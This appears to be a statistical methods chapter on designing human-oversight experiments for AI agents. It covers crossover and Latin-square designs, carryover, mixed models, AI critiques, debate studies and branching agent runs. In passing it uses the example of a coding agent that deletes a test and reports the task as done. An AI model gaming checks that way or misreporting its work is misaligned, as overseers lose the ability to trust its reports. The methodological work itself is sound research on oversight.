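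An ordinary paired test gives nearly the same estimate for these data, but it treats the improvement between occasions as noise. Bland recommends adjusting for the period in any case, because doing so has no disadvantage.

In a plain AB/BA crossover, human judges read the same runs twice. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used this design in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. High-school students checked the same 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an AI classifier. The sessions were four weeks apart, much less than the seven weeks after which radiologists no longer recognised X-rays.

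### Crossing the order with the set of runs

Judges who see each run only once need different runs in each period, so the experimenter has to balance the sets as well as the order:

| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on set 1 | B on set 2 |
| 2 | A on set 2 | B on set 1 |
| 3 | B on set 1 | A on set 2 |
| 4 | B on set 2 | A on set 1 |

With eight judges, two follow each sequence. Every run gets four verdicts under A and four under B. Under each condition, two of the four verdicts come from judges in their first period. The two sets again need equal numbers of faulty runs.

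Using only two of the sequences would not reduce the number of judgements, and it would mix up effects that the full scheme separates. Under sequences 1 and 2, everyone starts with A, so improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the critique. Under 1 and 4, judges always read set 1 from the transcript alone, so an easier set 2 looks like a benefit of the critique. Sequences 1 and 3 give a fair comparison of A and B, but everyone reads set 1 first, so a change between periods could come from either practice or the runs.

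Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, used a design like this last one. Thirty-four students looked for problems such as vague or contradictory wording in two software specifications, one with help from ChatGPT and one without, a week apart. Everyone inspected the specification for the game Arkanoid first and the one for Snake second. The students did better in the second session. Broccia and colleagues attribute this to learning, but the Snake specification may have been easier, and no analysis of these data can rule that out.

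*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used all four sequences to compare two versions of a tool that explains security warnings in program code. Each of the 24 participants judged whether warnings were real, using one version on a set of five warnings and the other version on a second set. Average accuracy was 46% with the old version and 53% with the new one (*p* = 0.59).

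Accuracy differed much more between the sets than between the tools. Participants were right on 41% of the warnings in one set and 64% in the other, although the researchers had matched the sets on the type of weakness and on the length and complexity of the code. If everyone had used the old tool on one set and the new tool on the other, this 23-point gap would have made the new tool look better or worse than it was, depending on which set it was used on.

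The researchers discovered from the session recording that one participant had used the tools in the wrong order. The groups therefore had 6, 7, 5 and 6 members, and participants used each tool 13 times with one set and 11 times with the other. With a 23-point gap between sets, that imbalance could shift the comparison by about 2 points. An oversight experiment should record the order each judge actually followed.

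### Three or more conditions

Suppose the experimenter adds a condition C, in which the judge also reads a debate between two AI systems about the run. A *Latin square* puts each condition once in each position: ABC, BCA, CAB. This balances practice and fatigue, but A immediately follows C in two of the three sequences and B never does. If the debate raised accuracy in the next period by 12 points, the average for A would rise by 8 points and the average for B would not change, so the critique would appear 8 points less helpful than it was.

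A *Williams square* is a Latin square in which each condition also follows every other condition equally often. One for four conditions is

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB.

Each of the 12 possible ordered pairs, such as A immediately followed by B, occurs exactly once. The square also contains the reverse of every sequence (CDBA is ABDC backwards), so each condition comes somewhere before each other condition in two of the four sequences. This balance helps with lessons that last longer than one period.

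With three conditions, this balance takes six sequences. The experimenter can rotate three sets of runs through the same six:

| Sequence | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on set 1 | B on set 2 | C on set 3 |
| 2 | B on set 3 | C on set 1 | A on set 2 |
| 3 | C on set 2 | A on set 3 | B on set 1 |
| 4 | C on set 3 | B on set 2 | A on set 1 |
| 5 | A on set 2 | C on set 1 | B on set 3 |
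| 6 | B on set 1 | A on set 3 | C on set 2 |

Judges now read A after C as often as they read B after C. The 12-point effect of the debate raises both averages by 4 points, so it cancels when the experimenter compares A with B.

Carryover from C does not cancel in comparisons with C itself, because C never follows C. The averages for the other two conditions each gain 4 points that the average for C does not, so the debate looks 4 points less helpful than it is. If carryover reaches only the next period, a quarter of the carryover difference between two conditions remains as bias in the four-condition square, half as much as in AB/BA.

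### Repeating a condition to measure carryover

In an AB/BA crossover, the experimenter can estimate carryover only by comparing different judges. Adding a third period that repeats the second condition, as in ABB/BAA, allows a comparison within judges. With the symbols of the earlier bias calculation, and π<sub>2</sub> and π<sub>3</sub> for the period effects, expected accuracy is:

| Sequence | First period | Second period | Third period |
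|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | *m*<sub>A</sub> | *m*<sub>B</sub> + π<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>A</sub> | *m*<sub>B</sub> + π<sub>3</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub> |
| BAA | *m*<sub>B</sub> | *m*<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub> | *m*<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>3</sub> + λ<sub>A</sub> |

Let *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and *D*<sub>3</sub> be the accuracy of the ABB group minus that of the BAA group in each period. Then

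λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub> = (*D*<sub>3</sub> − *D*<sub>2</sub>)/2

Δ = (*D*<sub>2</sub> + *D*<sub>3</sub> − 2*D*<sub>1</sub>)/4.

Neither carryover nor a constant difference in skill between the groups affects the estimate of Δ. The design requires a third period for every judge and a third set of runs. If the only noise is random variation in individual verdicts, the variance of the estimate is about an eighth higher than with AB/BA for the same total number of verdicts.

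This assumes that carryover affects only the next period and is the same whichever condition comes next. These assumptions may well not hold for critiques. Suppose judges learn from a critique to check the test files. This adds 10 points whenever they later work from the transcript alone, but nothing when they have a critique that points out the same faults. *D*<sub>2</sub> and *D*<sub>3</sub> are then both 10 points too low. The estimated carryover difference is zero, and the estimate of Δ is 5 points too low, exactly as in AB/BA. So the kind of carryover that a critique is most likely to leave may not be detectable even with the extra period.

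A design with the sequences AB, BA, AA and BB, where A is the transcript alone and B adds the critique, can detect whether the critique has a lasting effect on judges. The BA and AA groups both work from the transcript alone in the second period, but only the BA group has used the critique before, so the difference between their second-period results measures what the critique taught. This comparison needs many judges because it is between different people. With the values assumed earlier for skill, quirks and luck, and 20 runs per period, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lasting effect requires about 27 judges in each of those two groups.

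Broccia and colleagues report that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12 points between sessions, against about 7 points for those who started with it, and conclude that early use of ChatGPT may slow learning. But the two groups switched conditions between sessions, and in a two-sequence crossover, half of the difference between the gains is the estimated effect of the treatment. The difference therefore cannot by itself show that early use slows learning. To test that, the study needed an AA group, which stays in the same condition for both sessions.

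If 12 and 7 are raw gains, the estimated benefit of ChatGPT is 2.5 points, although the study's main estimate is that ChatGPT lowered scores by about 8. If the gains come from a statistical model that holds ChatGPT use constant, they depend on separating two effects using a single contrast, which this design does not allow. The claim about learning could still be true, but testing it would require a group that worked without ChatGPT in both sessions. The researchers could then compare that group's second-session scores with those of students who had started with ChatGPT.

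### Why a carryover test should not choose the analysis

In 1965 James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for AB/BA trials. The analyst first tests for unequal carryover and, if the test is not significant, uses the data from both periods. If it is significant, the analyst compares the two groups on the first period alone, which carryover cannot affect.

The test for carryover compares the groups on each person's average over both periods. Everyone receives both treatments, so these averages should differ between the groups only if carryover differs or if one group happens to have better performers. The test has low power, so analysts usually set its significance threshold at 10% instead of 5%.

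The two-stage procedure became routine. Senn recalls in *Testing Times* that the drug company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran it automatically. In 1989, Peter Freeman studied the two stages together and showed that they produce too many false positives.

Senn illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover. The ordinary crossover test was significant at the 5% level in 50 trials, as it should be, and the first-period test in 53. The two-stage procedure gave 91 significant results. The carryover test was falsely significant in 99 trials, and the first-period test was also significant in 48 of these, an error rate of nearly 50% instead of 5%.

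This happens because the carryover test and the first-period test share data. If chance puts better performers in one group, that group has a higher first-period score and a higher average over both periods. If a person's two scores have a correlation of *r*, the two comparisons have a correlation of √((1 + *r*)/2). Senn's simulation used *r* = 0.7, which gives 0.92. The ordinary crossover analysis compares each person's own two scores, so an unlucky split does not affect it. The two-stage procedure therefore switches to the first-period test, which an unlucky split does affect, in the trials where the groups are most likely to be unequal.

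A preliminary study by Johnson and colleagues shows how large the error could be. Twenty people judged security warnings with a prototype of the explanation tool and with Qodana, an existing code analyser:

| Group | Accuracy with prototype | Accuracy with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who used the prototype first | 52% | 56% |
| Ten people who used Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

In the first period alone, the prototype leads by 28 points (52% against 24%). When each person's results are compared with their own, the prototype is 4 points worse in one group and 6 points better in the other, which averages to a 1-point lead. Johnson and colleagues say that order dominated the results. By Senn's argument, the gap between the groups could equally have arisen because one group of ten happened to be better at the task.

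Some statisticians still recommend a preliminary test for carryover, including Wellek and Blettner (2012) in *On the Proper Use of the Crossover Design in Clinical Trials*, a guide for medical researchers. The argument for testing is that unequal carryover biases the crossover estimate, so the assumption of equal carryover is important enough to check.

A small study cannot provide that check. With eight judges, 40 runs and the earlier assumed values, the estimated carryover difference has a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than the effect of the critique. A test at the 10% level would detect a difference of 14 points only about one time in five. Baltay and colleagues detected no carryover (*p* = 0.554), but without an interval for the difference, this is weak evidence that there was none.

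Looking at the data is not a reliable way to detect carryover either. Bland describes a trial of the drug nicardipine in 20 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation disorder that causes attacks in the fingers and toes. Patients who took nicardipine first had on average 1 more attack on placebo than on the drug, while those who took placebo first had 12 more. Bland sees carryover in this pattern, because the drug may still have been working during the placebo period. But the averages would look the same if every patient had about 5.5 fewer attacks in the second period, for example because of warmer weather. The carryover test was not significant (*p* = 0.55).

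The full crossover analysis of this trial gives *p* = 0.045, and the first period alone gives *p* = 0.15. Bland finds Senn's objection to the two-stage procedure persuasive and accepts that nicardipine works, but would not trust the estimated size of the effect. This approach is sensible when suspected carryover would probably shrink the estimate.

An oversight experimenter should commit to the full crossover analysis before collecting verdicts. The report can also give the estimated carryover difference with its interval, and the first-period result as a supplement. Senn argues that the decision to use a crossover must rest on knowledge of the treatment, because statistical adjustment cannot fix carryover. In an oversight experiment, this means knowing what the critiques contain and whether judges could learn from them.

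### A model with judges and episodes

A mixed model estimates the effect of the critique while allowing for differences between judges and between runs. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a suitable one is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = μ + β*C* + π*T* + *j* + *j*′*C* + *e* + *e*′*C*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right verdict, which keeps the predicted chance *p* between 0 and 1. *C* is −½ under A and +½ under B, and *T* is −½ in the first period and +½ in the second. The judge's general skill is *j*, and *j*′ is how much more or less than average the critique helps that judge. The run's easiness is *e*, and *e*′ is how much more or less than average the critique helps on that run. The model treats *j*, *j*′, *e* and *e*′ as random draws and estimates how widely each varies.

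The analyst should also include whether each run is faulty, and let the critique's effect differ between faulty and sound runs. In the earlier example, this difference accounts for all the run-to-run variation in that effect.

The coefficient β is on the log-odds scale. An increase in accuracy from 60% to 75% doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3. The analyst recovers Δ by using the model to predict every verdict under both conditions and averaging the differences.

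A study with eight judges and 40 runs can estimate some of these terms much better than others:

| Term | Can eight judges and 40 runs estimate it? |
|---|---|
| Condition and period | Yes |
| Differences in difficulty between runs | Yes, from eight verdicts per run |
| Variation in the critique's effect between runs | Roughly, from four verdicts per run under each condition |
| Differences in skill between judges | Roughly |
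| Variation in the critique's effect between judges | Poorly |
| Quirks of one judge with one run | No, because each judge reads a run only once |
| Carryover difference | Hardly at all |

The variation between judges is hard to estimate because luck hides it. If the critique's true effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck and quirks add a spread of about 12 points to the gains the experimenter observes. The software may then estimate the true variation as zero. An analyst might be tempted to drop the term, but that makes the interval for Δ too narrow. With the earlier assumed values, the approximate results are:

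| Variation in the critique's effect that the model includes | Reported standard error | How often a 95% interval contains Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Between judges and between runs | 6.8 points | 95% |
| Between runs only | 5.8 points | 91% |
| Between judges only | 5.7 points | 90% |
| Neither | 4.5 points | 81% |

A simple check is to subtract each judge's accuracy in the first period from their accuracy in the second, then compare this difference between judges who started with A and those who started with B, as Bland does for patients. With eight judges, the interval should extend 2.45 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This interval accounts for differences between judges but does not show how the result would change with other runs. Similarly, the analysis by Baltay and colleagues accounts for repeated answers from the same student but not for variation between X-rays.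 They list a model that accounts for both as future work.

The 2015 guidelines by Vegas, Apa and Juristo for analysing crossovers in software engineering recommend mixed models with terms for treatment, period, sequence and participant. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 67 experiments from papers that cite these guidelines. They judged that researchers had properly addressed only 29.5% of the threats to validity that the guidelines cover. Researchers modelled carryover in about 3% of the experiments, and no analysis included all the recommended terms.

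The 3% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a two-period crossover gives so little information about carryover that the guidelines accept an analysis that only acknowledges it. Medical researchers have often failed to do even that. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* found that few of the crossover trials published in December 2000 reported on carryover.

The guidelines have a more important gap for oversight experiments. Frattini and colleagues leave for future work the effect of the material, such as the code a participant reads (*e* in the model above), and differences in how participants respond to a treatment (*j*′). An experimenter who copied the 2015 model would therefore omit the runs.

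### Dropout, unfinished runs and disputed labels

Dropout is a bigger problem for a crossover than for a study with one session. Baltay and colleagues randomly assigned 68 students, 34 to start with AI and 34 to start without it. A quarter of the students missed the second session, ten from the first group and seven from the second. The analysis covers the 51 who completed both sessions.

If the two orders have unequal numbers of participants, a simple average still contains part of the period effect. With 27 students in one order and 24 in the other, about 6% of the effect remains. If one of eight judges dropped out, leaving four in one order and three in the other, one-seventh of the effect would remain, so a 10-point improvement from practice would bias Δ by about 1.4 points. Including the period in the model removes this bias. A mixed model can also use the first-period verdicts of judges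 who drop out, so the experimenter should keep them.

Neither step helps if judges leave for reasons related to the conditions. For example, judges who struggle with bare transcripts may not return after a first session under A, which would leave that sequence with the judges who need the critique least. The experimenter should report dropout separately for each sequence, along with the first-period accuracy of those who left. Baltay and colleagues had background data on only seven of the 17 students who missed the second session, all from the group that started without AI.

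In the study by Johnson and colleagues, participants recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, although missing sessions were not a problem. Participants had 15 minutes for each set of five warnings, and a typical decision took 3.5 minutes. The first warning in a set took a median of 5.1 minutes because participants were still getting oriented. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy result as uninformative, not as evidence that the tools are equally good.

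The same shortage of data affects the paper's most striking result. The abstract reports that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times as high with the new tool, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

Coding runs will probably take longer to judge than these warnings, so the experimenter should use a pilot to check how many runs judges can finish. The runs should be shuffled separately for each judge. Otherwise, judges who don't finish will mostly miss the same runs.

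Baltay and colleagues also show how much the result can depend on the trusted answers. Measured against the labels that came with the X-rays, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently, agreed on final grades, and placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful category. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

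Most of the change came from leaving out the doubtful images, since the original labels also gave a non-significant gain on the same 27 images. The period effect also depended on the labels, with the odds of a right answer 24% lower in the second session by the panel's grades (*p* = 0.008) but practically unchanged by the original labels. Before any judge reads the agent runs, the experimenter should have experts identify the disputed ones and should decide whether to leave them out.

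## Can a judge decide first without help and then with it?

A judge can read a run once, record a verdict, then see the critique and revise the verdict in the same sitting. This *unaided-then-aided judging* gives a verdict under both conditions and takes little longer than one reading. The difference between the two verdicts measures what the critique adds after the judge has already reached a verdict. This effect may be larger or smaller than if the judge had the critique from the start.

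### One reading, two verdicts

In the running example, the judge takes four steps for each run:

1. She reads the transcript without the critique.
2. She records whether the agent's work is acceptable and how confident she is, from 0 to 100. The software locks this answer.
3. The software shows her the critique and keeps the transcript open.
4. She records a second verdict and confidence, which may be the same as the first.

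The confidence ratings show changes that the verdicts don't. If reading the critique lowers a judge's confidence that the work is acceptable from 95% to 55%, she still accepts it, but she is far more likely to ask a colleague to check it.

A judge who decides first without help and then with it is supposed to remember the run, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait for judges to forget, as they would with separate sessions. Haygood and colleagues call this sequential viewing and see no memory bias in it, because the person reading the image is meant to have the original in view when giving the second verdict. Of the 110 radiology experiments they reviewed, 22 used this design.

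Having a judge decide first without help and then with it also saves a lot of reading. If a transcript takes 40 minutes to read, and reading the critique and revising the verdict takes another five, one judge needs 30 hours to give both verdicts on all 40 runs. Reading every run twice would take about 53 hours.

Both verdicts come from the same reading, so much of the chance variation in that reading affects both. Suppose the judge is right on 24 of the 40 runs at first. After reading the critiques, she corrects seven of her 16 errors and changes one correct verdict to a wrong one. The gain is 15 points, as in the earlier example, but with eight discordant pairs instead of ten. The standard error falls from 7.5 points to 6.7, and the *p*-value of the exact McNemar test falls from 0.11 to 0.07.

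Beiden and colleagues (2002) compared separate and sequential readings in radiology and found roughly the same total variance in both. The advantage of sequential readings, which take place in a single sitting, is that the two verdicts share more of this variance, so more of it cancels when the two are compared.

### What the difference leaves out

A critique shown from the start can save the judge time by sending her straight to a fault at, say, step 212. It can also do harm if she checks only the faults it mentions. Neither can happen once she has read the whole transcript by herself. The design therefore suits a workplace where reviewers will decide first and consult the critique afterwards. If they will open the transcript and the critique together, the design doesn't measure the critique's effect under those conditions, though its estimate may still be close.

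Medical researchers use both arrangements. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 studies of AI help with chest images. In 19, readers had the AI output from the start of a separate session, and in 20 they saw it after giving their own verdict. One study, by Beyer and colleagues, did both and got opposite results. According to the review, AI marks shown from the start raised the share of lung nodules that radiologists found from 56.6% to 61.6% and added 43 seconds per image. Marks shown afterwards lowered the share from 56.5% to 52.9% and saved 20 seconds per image.

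Given the times, the review seems to have swapped the labels of the two arrangements. Looking at AI marks after a finished reading should take extra time, while a radiologist who starts with the marks can skip part of the search. If so, help from the start made these radiologists quicker and less thorough. Either way, the same AI system helped in one arrangement and hurt in the other.

### Commitment to the first verdict

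A judge who has just recorded a verdict may be reluctant to overturn it, which would make the critique look less useful than it is. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, suspected this after three radiologists assessed 500 breast lesions on ultrasound. The radiologists first scored each lesion alone, then saw the AI system's rating and scored it again. Four weeks later they scored 450 of the lesions with the rating in view from the start. The results below use a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

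| Radiologist | Without AI | AI after own verdict | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The average gain was 0.033 when the rating came second and 0.067 when it came first. The AI system alone scored 0.865, so the radiologists would have done better if they had followed it more often.

Commitment is only one possible reason for the difference. All three radiologists did the sessions in the same order, so by the second session they had practised with the system on 500 lesions, and they may have remembered some of its ratings. Some of the authors are also from the system's vendor, which has an interest in the larger gain.

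Earlier comparisons had mostly found similar results for the two arrangements. Barinov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the kind of task. Those studies tested AI systems that point out suspicious areas, and a radiologist can add an area to her list without retracting anything. A second opinion on whether a lesion is malignant may require her to admit she was wrong. A critique of an agent's run may likewise add something new, such as a deleted test the judge never noticed, or it may contradict her view that deleting the test was harmless. Having already committed to a decision probably matters more when the critique contradicts her.

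People with little confidence in their first answer give it up easily. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants estimated which of two answers was right before they saw anything from the AI system. In the first, they were right 55% of the time before questioning the model, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time afterward. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

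The second experiment found a form of commitment to the AI system's answer rather than to the participants' own estimates. The 106 participants gave their own estimate, read the AI system's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them still more confident in the AI system's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for being right.

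This affects the "unaided" verdict too. A coding agent usually ends its run with a message that the task is done, and a judge who reads this message may look for evidence that supports it before she sees a critique. Locking the first verdict doesn't remove this problem, but the experimenter could leave the agent's closing message out of the transcript under both conditions.

### A second look without help

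The extra time distorts the result in the opposite direction. A judge who returns to a transcript may notice a bug she missed or correct a careless answer, and in a before-and-after comparison, both look like effects of the critique. Because she knows that help is coming, she may also hurry her first verdict, which enlarges the apparent gain, or take special care to beat the critique, which shrinks it.

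A second look without help serves as the control. After the judge locks her first verdict, the software randomly either shows her the critique or asks her to check the transcript again for about the same time. In both cases, she then gives a second verdict. She does not know in advance which it will be, so her expectations affect both kinds of run equally. With eight judges, four can see the critique for a given run while the other four take the second look.

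A third group of runs, with the critique open from the start, would show the effect of commitment. The judges need to be new to these runs. The results might look like this:

| Procedure | First verdict right | Final verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then critique | 60% | 72% |
| Verdict, then second look without help | 60% | 65% |
| Critique from the start | none recorded | 75% |

In this invented example, the before-and-after gain is 12 points. Five of those points come from looking again, so the critique adds 7 points to a finished judgement. A judge who has the critique from the start does 15 points better than one who never sees it. Someone who ran only the before-and-after comparison would report 12 points, which measures neither of these effects.

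The control makes the estimate less precise. Suppose judges change 16% of their verdicts after a critique and 11% after a second look. If the experimenter treats all 320 verdicts as independent, the standard error is 2.1 points when every run gets the critique and 4.0 points when half get the second look instead. Reducing it to 2.1 points with the control included would take between three and four times as many verdicts.

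Recchia and colleagues had something close to this control. Ten people answered the questions in the second experiment with online research alone and were right 73% of the time. The two groups that also had the AI system's answer were right 74% and 73% of the time. In those two groups, the odds participants gave the correct answer roughly tripled between their first estimate and their last. The AI system may not explain that increase, because the ten people without it were right about as often. However, those ten were not a randomised group, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the average for such people could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%.

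When a judge decides each run first without help and then with it, the critique of one run can still affect the unaided verdict on the next. The experimenter cannot reverse the order within a run, because a judge cannot unread a critique. To detect this carryover, the experimenter can check whether unaided verdicts improve over the session and compare them with the verdicts of judges who never see a critique.

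### Six radiologists and 375 chest X-rays

A recent radiology study shows how verdicts made without help can change how a result is interpreted. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, tested an AI detection system at two settings. The sensitive setting marked more areas as suspicious, and the specific setting gave fewer false alarms. Six radiologists each read 375 chest X-rays four times. In the first session they read the images without AI and then with one setting. A month later they read them again without AI and then with the other setting. The researchers randomised which setting came first and did not tell the radiologists which one they had.

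In the table, sensitivity is the share of abnormalities that the radiologists found, and specificity is the share of images without the abnormality that they cleared.

| Finding and AI setting | Sensitivity, without → with AI | Specificity, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacities, sensitive | 88.7% → 92.0% | 54.8% → 52.3% |
| Lung opacities, specific | 87.9% → 91.1% | 59.1% → 57.3% |
| Fluid around the lung, sensitive | 85.6% → 89.8% | 85.4% → 88.5% |
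| Fluid around the lung, specific | 84.5% → 87.4% | 84.8% → 87.8% |
| Collapsed lung, sensitive | 93.1% → 94.3% | 99.7% → 99.2% |
| Collapsed lung, specific | 90.8% → 97.7% | 99.4% → 99.2% |

Tomiyama and colleagues call the comparison between readings with and without AI exploratory. The aided reading always came second, the cases were not in random order, and the analysis did not control for reading order or repeated exposure. Reading times fell by 41% and 46% with AI, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the radiologists having just read the same images, which makes a second reading faster even without AI.

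They are more confident in the comparison between the two settings, because a month separated those readings. Their main finding is that radiologists had higher specificity for lung opacities with the specific setting (57.3%) than with the sensitive one (52.3%). But most of this gap existed before the radiologists saw any AI output. They correctly cleared 812 of 1,416 readings with the specific setting and 740 with the sensitive one, a difference of 72. In the unaided readings just before, they had cleared 837 and 776, a difference of 61. The AI system lowered specificity by 1.8 points with the specific setting and 2.5 points with the sensitive one, so the choice of setting accounts for less than one point of the gap.

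The same six people read the same images without help on both occasions, but their specificity differed by more than four points. Readers' strictness apparently drifts over a month, and with only six readers the drift may not average out between settings. Recording only the aided verdicts would have hidden this difference.

### Beliefs before and after an AI debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study scalable oversight. Its 68 judges assessed whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. They recorded a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with AI advisers based on GPT-4o, and then answered again. Each session took about 11 minutes and was either a debate or a consultancy. In the consultancies, the single consultant was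 again right half the time.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Converted to counts, the reported percentages give:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right at first | 283 | 275 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 74 | 79 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 43 | 85 |
| Right at the end | 314 | 269 |

Judges corrected about as many errors with a consultant as with a debate. They did better with debate because far fewer of them gave up a correct answer.

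The paper reports that final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate judges started 1.8 points ahead, and subtracting that lead leaves an advantage of about 8 points. For skeptics, the advantage shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.0. However, subtracting the first verdict adds noise when its correlation with the final verdict is below about 0.5, and here the correlation was 0.42 for debate and 0.23 for consultancy. A regression that adjusts for the first verdict is a better correction, and it puts the overall advantage at about 9.5 points.

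Consultancy partly controls for the effect of a second look, since judges in both groups had time to reconsider. But consultancy also misled judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much of debate's 6.9-point gain came from reconsidering. That share may have been small. In 225 sessions where the consultant argued for the judge's initial answer, judges changed 31 answers, 17 to the right one and 14 to the wrong one, for a net gain of only 1.3 points. However, hearing a consultant agree is not the same as checking an answer alone.

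Recording a verdict did not commit these judges very firmly. When the consultant argued against their first answer, they changed it in 133 of 223 sessions. In debates, judges who were initially wrong corrected themselves 61.5% of the time if their confidence was low and 33.3% if it was high. Some of the resistance to changing a verdict may come from beliefs the judges had held since the pandemic, which they would have brought to the debate even without giving a first verdict. To separate the effect of these beliefs from that of recording a verdict, Rahman and colleagues would have needed a group that saw the debate before giving any answer.

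## What can be paired when the oversight changes the episode?

A supervisor who can question, correct or stop an agent changes what it does next, so each oversight condition produces its own episodes. The experimenter can still pair the conditions by task, or let two runs share their first part. Neither method removes the random variation in the part of the run that differs.

The outcome measure also differs. With a stored episode, the experimenter scores the judge's verdict, but with live oversight, the experimenter usually scores whether the task ended well, for example whether the final code passes hidden tests.

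### How much variance still cancels

Suppose a coding agent works alone in one condition, and a reviewer can interrupt it in the other. Whether a run succeeds depends partly on the task and partly on luck, such as which file the agent opens first. Let σ<sub>task</sub>² be the variance between tasks and σ<sub>run</sub>² the variance between runs of the same task. If the reviewer helps equally on every task, two separate runs share only the task part, so

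ρ = σ<sub>task</sub>² / (σ<sub>task</sub>² + σ<sub>run</sub>²).

The correlation equals the share of the variance due to the task. Wang derives the general version for two models answering the same question. Their answers are independent given the question, so the covariance between their scores equals the covariance, across questions, between their average scores on each question.

For example, suppose the total variance in each condition is 0.24, as it is when 60% of runs succeed, with 0.072 from tasks and 0.168 from luck. Pairing on the task then gives ρ = 0.3 and a paired-difference variance of 2 × 0.168 = 0.336, compared with 0.24 at ρ = 0.5. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain requires about 117 tasks at ρ = 0.3 and 84 at ρ = 0.5. Each of the 117 tasks needs a run in both conditions, or 234 runs in all, whereas a study of stored episodes with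 ρ = 0.5 could use 84 recordings.

The next table divides the same variance more finely. In this invented example, 10% comes from the type of task, 15% from differences between tasks of the same type, 5% from the starting state, 20% from chance before a branching point and 50% from chance after it.

| What the two runs share | What cancels | ρ | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same run up to a branching point | Task, starting state and luck so far | 0.50 | 84 |
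| The same task and starting state | Task and starting state | 0.30 | 117 |
| The same task, but a changed environment | Task only | 0.25 | 126 |
| The same type of task | Average difficulty of that type | 0.10 | 151 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 167 |

The environment can change between runs, as when prices on a live website have changed since the first run. The experimenter restores a saved copy of the repository and files before each run to keep the starting state the same.

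If the reviewer rescues some tasks and disrupts others, ρ will be lower than in the table. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, can favour some agents over others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both oversight conditions should therefore use the same scaffold. If the reviewer's interface also changes the agent's tools, the comparison mixes the effect of the oversight with the effect of the tools.

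### Branching from a shared beginning

To create a branch, the experimenter runs the agent to a chosen step, saves the conversation and the state of the environment, and continues from there under each condition. Branching later means the two runs share more of their random variation, but it leaves less of the episode for the oversight to change.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, compared choices from the same decision point in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run to that point and kept the replay only if it matched the original at every step. From there they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner, and quitting. At points where a model estimated the risk of failure at above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. An ordinary log records the outcome of only one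 choice, so it could not have distinguished these cases.

Each continuation is still a single draw. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues reran both the continuation and the handover five times from 72 points in ALFWorld and 72 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science tasks. At 70 of the ALFWorld points and 68 of the ScienceWorld points, the reruns matched the single draw on whether handing over beat continuing. Long coding tasks may well be less predictable, since ALFWorld episodes last at most 20 steps and the expert in them follows a plan.

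Collecting both continuations took about twice as long as collecting one. Branching saves the most compute when the shared part is long. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), which uses branches to train agents, gives the compute for *K* continuations as *C*<sub>p</sub> + *KC*<sub>c</sub>, where *C*<sub>p</sub> is the compute for the shared part and *C*<sub>c</sub> the compute for one continuation. Separate runs would use *K*(*C*<sub>p</sub> + *C*<sub>c</sub>). Four continuations from the halfway point therefore use as much compute as two and a half full runs instead of four.

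The experimenter should also rerun the branch without an intervention. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, replays the run from that step, and attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document. This attribution is valid only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly. The risk of error is greatest when the experimenter branches just before known failures, because some reruns would have succeeded without the intervention, and their success would be wrongly attributed to it.

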